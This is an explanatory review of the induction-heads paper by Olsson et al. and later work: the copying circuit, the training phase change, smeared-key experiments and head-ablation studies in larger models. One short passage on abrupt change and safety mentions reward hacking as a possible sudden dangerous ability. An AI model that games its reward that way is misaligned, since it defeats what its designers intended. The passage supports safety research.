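# "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022): the claim, its six lines of evidence and later tests

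## What induction heads are and what the paper claimed

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If "Mr Dursley" appeared a page ago and "Mr" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found these heads in very small models and explained how they work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021). Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that this simple circuit might account for most of what large language models gain from their context.

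A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. After training the weights stay fixed, but the model still predicts the later parts of a document better than the early parts because it has more preceding text to use. This improvement is called in-context learning.

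The paper studies transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Ordinary transformers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which determines which earlier tokens to read and what information to carry forward from them. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Because only attention heads move information between positions, they are the obvious place to look for the source of in-context learning.

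### Taking small models apart

Elhage and colleagues wanted to work out a trained transformer's algorithm from its weights, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. To simplify the problem, they studied models with at most two layers and left out MLP layers, which they had found much harder to understand. They called this omission a major weakness; MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

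Their main tool was a way of splitting an attention head in two. A head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each available position into a key. The better a key fits the query, the more attention the head pays to that position. $W_V$ then extracts information from the positions that receive attention, and $W_O$ writes it into the residual stream at the current position. The output at position $i$ is

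$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. (Softmax turns a row of scores into shares that add up to one.) The four matrices only ever occur in pairs. The pair $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which fixes where the head attends, and the pair $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which fixes what it copies from there. A researcher can study either without the other.

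A model with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". One attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which a head at B attends back to A and raises the probability of C. In "keep … in mind", the QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and the OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind", but nothing relates all three at once, so a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often. They also found that most heads in a one-layer model (10 out of 12 in one case) copy, meaning that they attend to a token and make that same token more likely. This is already a crude form of in-context learning, though a head can copy a token only to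 places where the training data made it a plausible successor.

### The circuit, step by step

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. In Q-composition the later head's queries depend on the earlier head's output, and in K-composition its keys do. Both change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the important link was K-composition between a single previous-token head in the first layer, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one, and several induction heads in the second.

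Take a text of seven tokens in which the model has split "Dursley" into three pieces and must now predict the eighth token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | saw | Mr | D |
| Mark: "preceded by …" | – | Mr | D | urs | ley | saw | Mr |

The previous-token head supplies the bottom row. At position 3, it attends to position 2 and writes the information "preceded by D" into the residual stream. It does the equivalent at every other position. This information occupies different dimensions of the vector from the token itself, so the two do not interfere.

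In the second layer, the induction head at position 7 forms its query from the current token, "D", and its keys from the marks. It therefore attends to position 3, whose mark is "D", and not to the earlier "D" at position 2, whose mark is "Mr". The head then copies the token at position 3, "urs", and raises its logit. Once "urs" is at position 8, the same steps lead to position 4 and "ley", so an induction head tends to reproduce whole passages. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

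The part of the attention score that does this work has the form

$$\text{score}(i,j) = t_i^\top\, W\, t_{j-1}$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $W$ gives high values when its two tokens are the same. The previous-token head provides the shift from $j$ to $j-1$. An ordinary one-layer model has no means of making that shift. A head computes its score from the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer these hold nothing about neighbouring tokens. The score for position 3 would have to depend on the token at position 2, which no earlier head has yet carried over. More heads in the same layer would not help, since they run in parallel and cannot read each other's output.

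To test this account against the weights, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. Suppose $M$ is the OV circuit written as a matrix from tokens to logits, and $v$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is positive, that combination of tokens raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The induction heads, and no other heads, had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the OV circuit and the matching matrix $W$. The authors had first noticed these heads by their strong K-composition, which raises a worry about circularity, but strong composition need not be positive and has no bearing on the OV circuit. The test is also imperfect because some matrices with only positive eigenvalues still lower the logits of certain tokens they ought to copy. The authors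 treated the result as strong evidence of copying on average, but not as proof. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

The two-head circuit is a minimal version, and real heads do more. Elhage and colleagues found a bug in their code after publication, and their corrected diagram shows two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a comment that appeared with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much the minimal version leaves out in similar two-layer models, which are about the simplest that can have induction heads. Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention with attention to exactly the previous token, and this avoided 99% of the increase in loss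 caused by removing the head. For the induction head, an idealised induction pattern avoided only about 65% of the increase. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points, leaving around a quarter unexplained.

The circuit does not work this way in all models. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that it uses a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. In the example, an earlier head at position 7 would attend to the previous "D" and copy its position, 2. The induction head would then use Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attend to position 3. Anthropic's own models kept position information out of the residual stream, so they could not use this mechanism.

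### A definition by behaviour

In 2021 the term "induction head" had covered a cluster of mechanisms and behaviours that tended to occur together. The 2022 study needed something firmer, and something that would work on models of up to 13 billion parameters, with MLP layers, whose circuits the team could not read off the weights. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by what it does when a model processes a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. It must have two properties:

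- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens rule out a head that simply attends to words which would make sense next. Both properties are matters of degree. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that lands on the correct token, which *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) writes, for a random sequence of $n$ tokens and its repeat, as

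$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

with $n$ usually 50. In small attention-only models the behavioural scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measures, so there the old and new definitions pick out much the same heads.

The definition doesn't specify the mechanism in large models. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, says that readers routinely combine the two-head circuit from 2021 with the claim from 2022 and conclude that someone has worked out how these heads operate in large models, which nobody had done. The post adds that a head may do something quite elaborate on natural text and fall back on plain induction only when random tokens give it nothing else to use. This seems right, and it means that a high score identifies a head worth studying but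 doesn't establish what the head is for.

Later researchers have also applied the definition loosely. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) grants that an induction head should in principle show both properties, but uses prefix matching alone as a proxy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head with an average attention score above 0.3. Requiring both properties can greatly reduce the count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both criteria to the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It sets the cut-off for each criterion at the top 5%, so about 51 heads meet each one, but only 7 meet both. Olsson and colleagues had also found heads in their larger models that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

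### Two measures of in-context learning

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this literature, and the claim about induction heads depends on which one is meant. The better known is few-shot accuracy, from the 2020 paper on GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and checked whether the model could do the next one. The other meaning, from work on scaling laws in the same year, is how the loss falls from early tokens to later ones in ordinary text.

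Olsson and colleagues chose the second. Their measure, the token-loss difference, is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many documents. The paper's formula reverses this subtraction, though part of its prose uses the order given here, in which a larger positive number means more in-context learning. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th would score 0.4. The positions are somewhat arbitrary, but by the 50th token a model has generally had the chance to pick up the language and type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token samples.

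The authors preferred this measure because it is more general and does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model can get a good token-loss difference by getting better at predicting names and phrases that a document has already used, which is what induction heads do. Translating a new word after three examples may require a different mechanism. Evidence that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference therefore does not show that they also produce most few-shot accuracy.

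### The hypothesis and the case for it

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that large models contain circuits that complete patterns in a "fuzzy" way, using the same mechanism as the induction heads in two-layer models, or a similar one. A literal induction head turns [A][B] … [A] into [B]. A fuzzy one would turn [A\*][B\*] … [A] into [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in some internal representation. If A\* and A are the same word in French and English, such a head could help translate a sentence. The second part is that these circuits perform most of the in-context learning in large models.

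Olsson and colleagues described their evidence for this as "preliminary and indirect", and said that they wanted to establish a norm of reporting such evidence even when it is inconclusive. It came from 34 transformers, which they followed over the course of training, and they arranged it as six arguments:

1. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, the phase change, and the token-loss difference jumps in the same period.
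2. A change to the architecture that makes induction heads easier to form brings the jump forward, or produces one in a model that otherwise has none.
3. Removing induction heads from small trained models (ablation) greatly reduces the token-loss difference.
4. Some heads in large models that meet the literal definition also translate or match abstract patterns.
5. The mechanism is understood in small models, and it could extend naturally from exact tokens to more abstract features.
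6. Small and large models look alike on the measurements the team could make, so the same mechanism may be at work in both.

The authors then graded the case as a whole, giving the strongest support they had for each version of the claim:

| Induction heads contribute … | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
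| the majority of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper is best known for the hypothesis in the bottom right cell. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models because the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size. Their claim about large models therefore rested mainly on what they could observe during training.

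## Observing models during training: the phase change

The observational evidence comes from snapshots, copies of each model that Olsson and colleagues saved at many points in its training and measured in the same way. They trained the small models, which had one to six layers, on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each, roughly one every 50 million tokens. They saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each of the six full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the number of training steps doubled from one snapshot to the next. The team trained each of the 34 models once, so the data do not show how much the results would vary between runs.

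### Four changes at once

Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which four things changed together. The token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed, as judged by their prefix-matching scores. The loss curve showed a small bump, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. The model's predictions as a whole began to change in a different direction. Olsson and colleagues call this period the phase change and compare it to ice melting.

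A token-loss difference of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times higher at token 500 than at token 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. Before the phase change, the ratio was below 1.2. Even a small visible bump in the loss curve suggests that a large share of the model's predictions changed, because the curve averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would not visibly change it.

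To track how the models' predictions changed overall, the team took one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded every snapshot's loss on each token. Each snapshot's losses define a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and a model's successive snapshots form a path through it. The team used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points were most spread out. When plotted along the first two directions, the paths turned sharply during the phase change.

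One-layer models showed none of the four changes. This is expected from the two-head circuit, but one-layer models also lack every other mechanism that needs two layers.

The paper's main argument places the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models. Its technical details give about 1 to 3 billion for the small ones. The authors report that the phase change did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, but the small models' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with this earlier window. The schedule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models followed it too and had no phase change. The phase change also appeared when the authors trained small models on books alone.

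Most of what changed was the prediction of repeated text. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after the phase change on the opening of *Harry Potter*. The last piece of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict because the name had already appeared several times. "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and the model now predicted it again. This mistake is stronger evidence of copying than the improvement is, since a general gain in skill would not make "Potter" less likely. Olsson and colleagues offered the passage only as an illustration, but a later training experiment called HAPAX also suggests that the phase change mainly reflects copying.

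### What the coincidence leaves open

Olsson and colleagues thought it very unlikely that two such sharp changes would coincide by chance in so many models. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appeared during the phase change, but they explained why induction heads might not account for all of that share.

The timing is hard to establish in the large models. Their snapshots fell at about 2.1 billion tokens and then at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one landed between 2.5 and 5 billion. Any two changes that happen between the same pair of snapshots will look simultaneous. The small models had about 40 snapshots in their window, so the coincidence there is much more informative.

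A more serious possibility is that induction heads and the jump in in-context learning share a cause. The phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, which induction heads require. Many other circuits might then appear at the same time, and induction heads would merely be the easiest to recognise. The correlation would be just as tight even if they contributed only a small part of the improvement. To learn whether the formation of induction heads produced the jump, researchers have to interfere with that formation during training. More snapshots would not settle the question, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing heads from a finished model shows only that the model needs them at that stage.

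### The constant 0.4 nats

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, and further training barely changes it, although one would expect larger and better-trained models to gain more from their context. The choice of positions does not explain the result, because models of different sizes still came out nearly equal when the team compared the last token of the full 8,192-token context with various earlier ones.

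Large and small models have similar in-context learning scores partly because the score is the difference between the losses at two positions. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over small models within the first ten tokens. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.5 nats at token 50 and 3.1 at token 500, while a large model has losses of 2.3 and 1.9. Both score 0.4. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 3% to 4.5% in the small model and from 10% to 15% in the large one. The large model has already made the easy gains by token 50, so its 0.4 nats probably require a more sophisticated use of the context. The authors could not explain why the large model's extra ability and the extra difficulty should balance so closely.

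The same reasoning applies within one training run. The loss at token 50 keeps falling after the phase change, so the loss at token 500 must fall by the same amount to keep the difference constant, and new mechanisms may cause that fall. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

In the later paper *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three openly available models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, through their training. The number of strong induction heads settled early, but the heads themselves changed. Of all the heads that belonged to the circuit either when it formed or at the end, only about a third belonged to it at both times. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads almost completely lost the induction pattern. The fraction is coarse because the final circuits have only a few heads, and in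 OLMo it reflects heads joining, with none leaving. The new heads are also induction heads, so the turnover doesn't establish the change of mechanism that Olsson et al. had in mind.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found more continuity in a 3-billion-parameter model grown by duplicating layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, emerged later than induction heads in the same study, which comes closer to the appearance of a new mechanism.

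### From small models to large ones

The sixth argument of the 2022 paper extends the conclusion from small models to large ones, for which the team had similar measurements but no ablations. Models of all sizes with more than one layer went through the phase change, gained about the same amount of in-context learning, followed similar paths on the map of predictions and formed induction heads. The team asked where the mechanism would change if it depended on size, and why there was no visible sign of the change.

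One answer is that these measurements were poorly suited to finding such a sign. The token-loss difference is nearly equal in models that differ greatly in how well they predict, so similar values are weak evidence that the models work in the same way. Few-shot accuracy, by contrast, rose markedly with model size in the GPT-3 paper. Finding induction heads in a large model also doesn't show how much of its in-context learning they account for.

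Some measurements also differed with model size. In the small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer, while in the two largest models most of them formed in the first half of the layers. Heads that matched prefixes but did the opposite of copying appeared only in models with more than 16 layers.

The authors' preferred alternative was that larger models have more heads and so have room for other circuits that combine layers. Above some size, these might together account for more of the jump than induction heads do. This is the shared-cause objection again, with a reason to expect it to be stronger for larger models. Olsson and colleagues graded the sixth argument as an analogy, which seems right. It makes the hypothesis a reasonable first guess for large models but adds little independent support.

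### When and why the heads form

Later research supports the continuity between small and large models in one respect, the timing. Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider trained models under many different settings for *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* and also examined existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form. The number of training tokens at that point was approximately

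$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights), $C$ is the context size (the length of each sequence in tokens) and $T$ is a constant of about 570,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences the figures are about 410 million tokens and 770 updates. Larger batches thus bring the heads forward in updates but delay them in tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

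The formula is less accurate for the original small models. They processed about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update, so the formula predicts a start at around 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported window of 1 to 3 billion. Their context was longer than any in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, and the slow rise of the learning rate may also have delayed the change. Xu's data are too coarse to test the formula. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head formed somewhere between 1 and 6 billion tokens, and the first published snapshot of OLMoE, at 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads.

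Some models never formed induction heads, either because the context was 16 tokens or shorter or because too few of the training texts contained a repeated pair of tokens. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often an earlier token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads failed to form if either value was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. If the same token followed only 10% of the time, no amount of repetition was enough. In artificial data where each token was independent of the one before, even very frequent and reliable repetition did not produce heads with the usual attention pattern. Models seem to acquire induction heads because ordinary text repeats itself often and predictably enough for copying to improve their predictions.

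Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached a similar view by studying individual training samples. They estimated how much each sample contributed to induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. The most helpful samples were highly repetitive, and many consisted of LaTeX or XML code. Such samples occurred evenly throughout the training data, so a sudden increase in them could not have caused the jump. The heads continued to develop even when the team ignored 95% of the samples in the critical period. They conclude that useful signal accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold.

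Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) make it clearer why steady accumulation should produce a jump in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a toy task in which a model sees $N$ pairs of an item and its label, then one of the items again, and must supply its label. Their simplified transformer has two attention heads and an output layer. For their main proof, they assumed that all weights start at zero, that each update averages over all possible data, and that rotating all the item vectors leaves their distribution unchanged.

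The last assumption carries the proof. If a rotation leaves the data unchanged, it must also leave unchanged the average gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights. Only very regular matrices have this property, such as multiples of the identity matrix. Weights that start at zero therefore keep a regular form throughout training. The model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item's vector, yet training can move them in only 19 independent directions. In experiments, three of these accounted for the induction head:

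- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that followed its earlier occurrence.
- $\gamma$ turns the label found in this way into the model's output.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the head formed slightly faster. Under some further assumptions, they proved that the three emerge in reverse order. $\gamma$ can start to grow first because an untrained head averages over the whole context, which includes the correct label. $\beta$ grows next, from a very weak signal about the item that preceded each label. Once both have grown, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and grows quickly. The time needed to form the complete head increases with $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. The long delay followed by rapid growth resembles the jump in real models, although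 the proof covers only this toy setting.

In the toy task, a longer context makes the heads form more slowly, whereas in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments it reduced the number of updates they needed. The two results are compatible because a longer context in ordinary text supplies more tokens per update and more repetitions to learn from, while in the toy task it only adds pairs that distract from the relevant one.

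Growth rates like those of Muşat and colleagues cannot establish whether the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that a gradual transition can have them too. They analysed only the previous-token step in a one-layer network and varied the amount of training data. With the usual softmax attention, the preferred solution switched abruptly, at around 300 training examples, from attending to all positions equally to attending to the previous one. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the same pattern developed gradually. At least in this simple case, the abruptness comes from softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use.

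### Abrupt change and safety

Another reason Olsson and colleagues studied the phase change is that some abilities, such as multi-digit addition, appear suddenly as models train or grow, and a dangerous one might do the same. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In Lavie and colleagues' version of the concern, a model might move into a higher risk class without warning, leaving no chance to prepare.

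The formation of induction heads was convenient to study because it happens in small models and within a short stretch of training, and it involves a circuit researchers already understood. As far as the authors knew, no one had previously given a mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. They hoped this phase change would be a "Rosetta stone" linking the study of circuits, how networks learn, and scaling laws.

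*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the phase change in a controlled few-shot task. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in its context, and the loss then dropped as induction circuits formed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked individual heads in a two-layer model using a measure of the complexity of selected weights. The model's two induction heads developed at different times, so what looks like one event in the token-loss difference can have several stages.

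There may also be early signs of the phase change. Xu measured how many independent directions each head's output used. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number had risen about tenfold by 0.5 billion tokens, while the induction pattern was still almost absent at 1 billion. The same rise precedes other kinds of specialisation, so it indicates only that a head is acquiring some function, not which one. This and the formula for timing show that an abrupt change can be partly predictable. But researchers made these predictions for an ability they already knew how to measure, and they might have no such test for a new and dangerous one.

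## Changing the model: altered architecture, removed heads, altered training

Researchers could not separate the effect of induction heads from that of anything else that forms during the phase change just by watching models train. So Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture of their small models before training and removed heads afterwards. Later researchers removed heads from much larger models and altered the training itself. Whether induction heads appear to matter depends largely on how the experimenters measured in-context learning.

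### Induction in a single layer

An ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads because the key at each position holds information about that position's token and not about the one before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with what they called a "smeared key" architecture. Each head $h$ gets one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and its key at position $j$ becomes

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

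The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha^h$ into a value between 0 and 1, so the head can learn any mix of the current token's key and the previous one's. If the value is close to 0, the key at position $j$ comes mostly from the token at $j-1$. In the "Mr Dursley" example, the key at position 3 would then come mostly from "D". The query from the second "D" matches that key, so the head attends to position 3. Smearing changes only the keys, so the head still copies the token at position 3, "urs". One layer can therefore perform induction without a previous-token head.

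If induction heads cause most of the jump in the token-loss difference, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change. It did, while an ordinary one-layer model with the same training did not. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, a deeper model with smeared keys should make part of the improvement early and the rest at the usual time. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than its ordinary counterpart. The main text reports this result for "two-layer and larger models", but the technical details list only one- and two-layer models with smeared keys.

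The one-layer result partly answers the shared-cause objection. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so a general ability to combine layers cannot explain its jump. Some doubt remains because smeared keys also let a head respond to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could improve predictions in ways other than induction.

Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, meaning that they are enough to produce it in a model that can do little else. Larger models have room for other mechanisms, so the experiment shows much less about them. The authors rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

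### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues considered ablation their strongest evidence. They removed one head at a time from the small models, at many points in training, and measured the losses on 10,000 texts each time. In total, they ran more than 50,000 such ablations.

Setting a head's output to zero would also change where later heads attend, so Olsson et al. used a pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the model once and saved all its attention patterns, then ran it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and every pattern fixed at its saved value. Later heads still attended to the same positions and lost only what the missing head would have added to the information they copied. Removing a previous-token head this way does not disrupt the induction heads that depend on it, so the method attributes the copying mostly to the induction heads.

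From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing these heads also moved the models' predictions back towards what they had been before the phase change. The inference is fairly direct because, with the attention patterns fixed, an attention-only model's logits are a sum of contributions from its heads, apart from a final rescaling, and ablating a head subtracts the terms that involve it.

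Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. In Olsson et al.'s explanation, a model can often predict a token either from its general knowledge of language or from the context. Damaging that general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute, so the difference grows even though the model has become worse.

MLP layers weaken the inference because they respond to combinations of inputs, so the effects of different heads do not simply sum. Removing a head might push an MLP layer outside its usual range and do damage unrelated to the head's function. Or an MLP layer might normally use two heads but work with only one, in which case each head would look dispensable. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports exceptions that it could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite of the usual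 effect on the token-loss difference. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

Ablating the full-scale models would have taken too much compute. The compute required grows roughly as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 10,000 times as much as the 13-million-parameter one. The causal evidence in the 2022 paper therefore covers only models with up to six layers.

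### Removing heads from larger models

The first study of a much larger model was *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2023), which used OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues estimated how much each of its 4,608 attention heads mattered for 14 language tasks, then removed the heads a tenth of the total at a time, least important first. Average accuracy with five examples in the prompt barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

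The heads that mattered overlapped with the induction heads. The model kept much of its total prefix-matching score after the 20% of heads that mattered least were removed, and the score fell sharply only after 40% were removed. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that this is a correlation, since they did not remove the induction heads themselves.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average over a large set of texts (mean ablation). As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

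In one group of tasks the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a rule, such as "Q A Q A", and "Bar" if they were random. In another it labelled pairs of words by category, for instance a fruit and an animal as "Foo" and a piece of furniture and a profession as "Bar". With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had the following accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
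|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (Q A Q A) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier. On the repetition task, doing this to 1% of the heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern. Results varied more on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of the heads cut the benefit of examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On hate-speech detection, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

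These experiments extended the causal evidence to few-shot accuracy and to models with billions of parameters. But the answer was usually a label already in the prompt, so a head could supply it by finding the right example and copying its label. Crosbie and Shutova also did not check whether the heads they removed had other functions.

### Function-vector heads

Two other research groups had discovered function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding these heads' output for a task such as naming a country's capital to a model's internal state can make the model perform that task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

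To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^t$ is the average output of head $a$ on intact prompts for task $t$, and $f$ gives the model's probabilities. A high score means the head carries information about the task that the shuffled examples do not provide.

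The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by prefix-matching score were mostly different. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the leading function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on prefix matching, and the leading induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove heads that encode the task.

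Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They used mean ablation on between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Without the control, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. With the control, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The two types of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between their effects widened with model size.

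The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. In the smallest models, removing either type had no noticeably greater effect than removing random heads. That result fits poorly with the original ablations, where induction heads accounted for nearly all of the token-loss difference in models at least as small. The results may differ because the two studies removed heads in different ways and from different models.

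The comparison of few-shot accuracy is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Their control also spares only the top 2% of induction heads, so a function-vector head at the 95th percentile for induction counts as a non-induction head. The result is good evidence that larger models can do few-shot tasks without most of their purely literal induction heads, but weaker evidence that nothing like induction is involved.

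Yin and Steinhardt also attribute part of the disagreement with the 2022 paper to model size. They describe that study as covering attention-only models of one to three layers, but it also covered much larger models with MLP layers. Their point about size does hold for its ablations, which included models of up to six layers, with and without MLPs.

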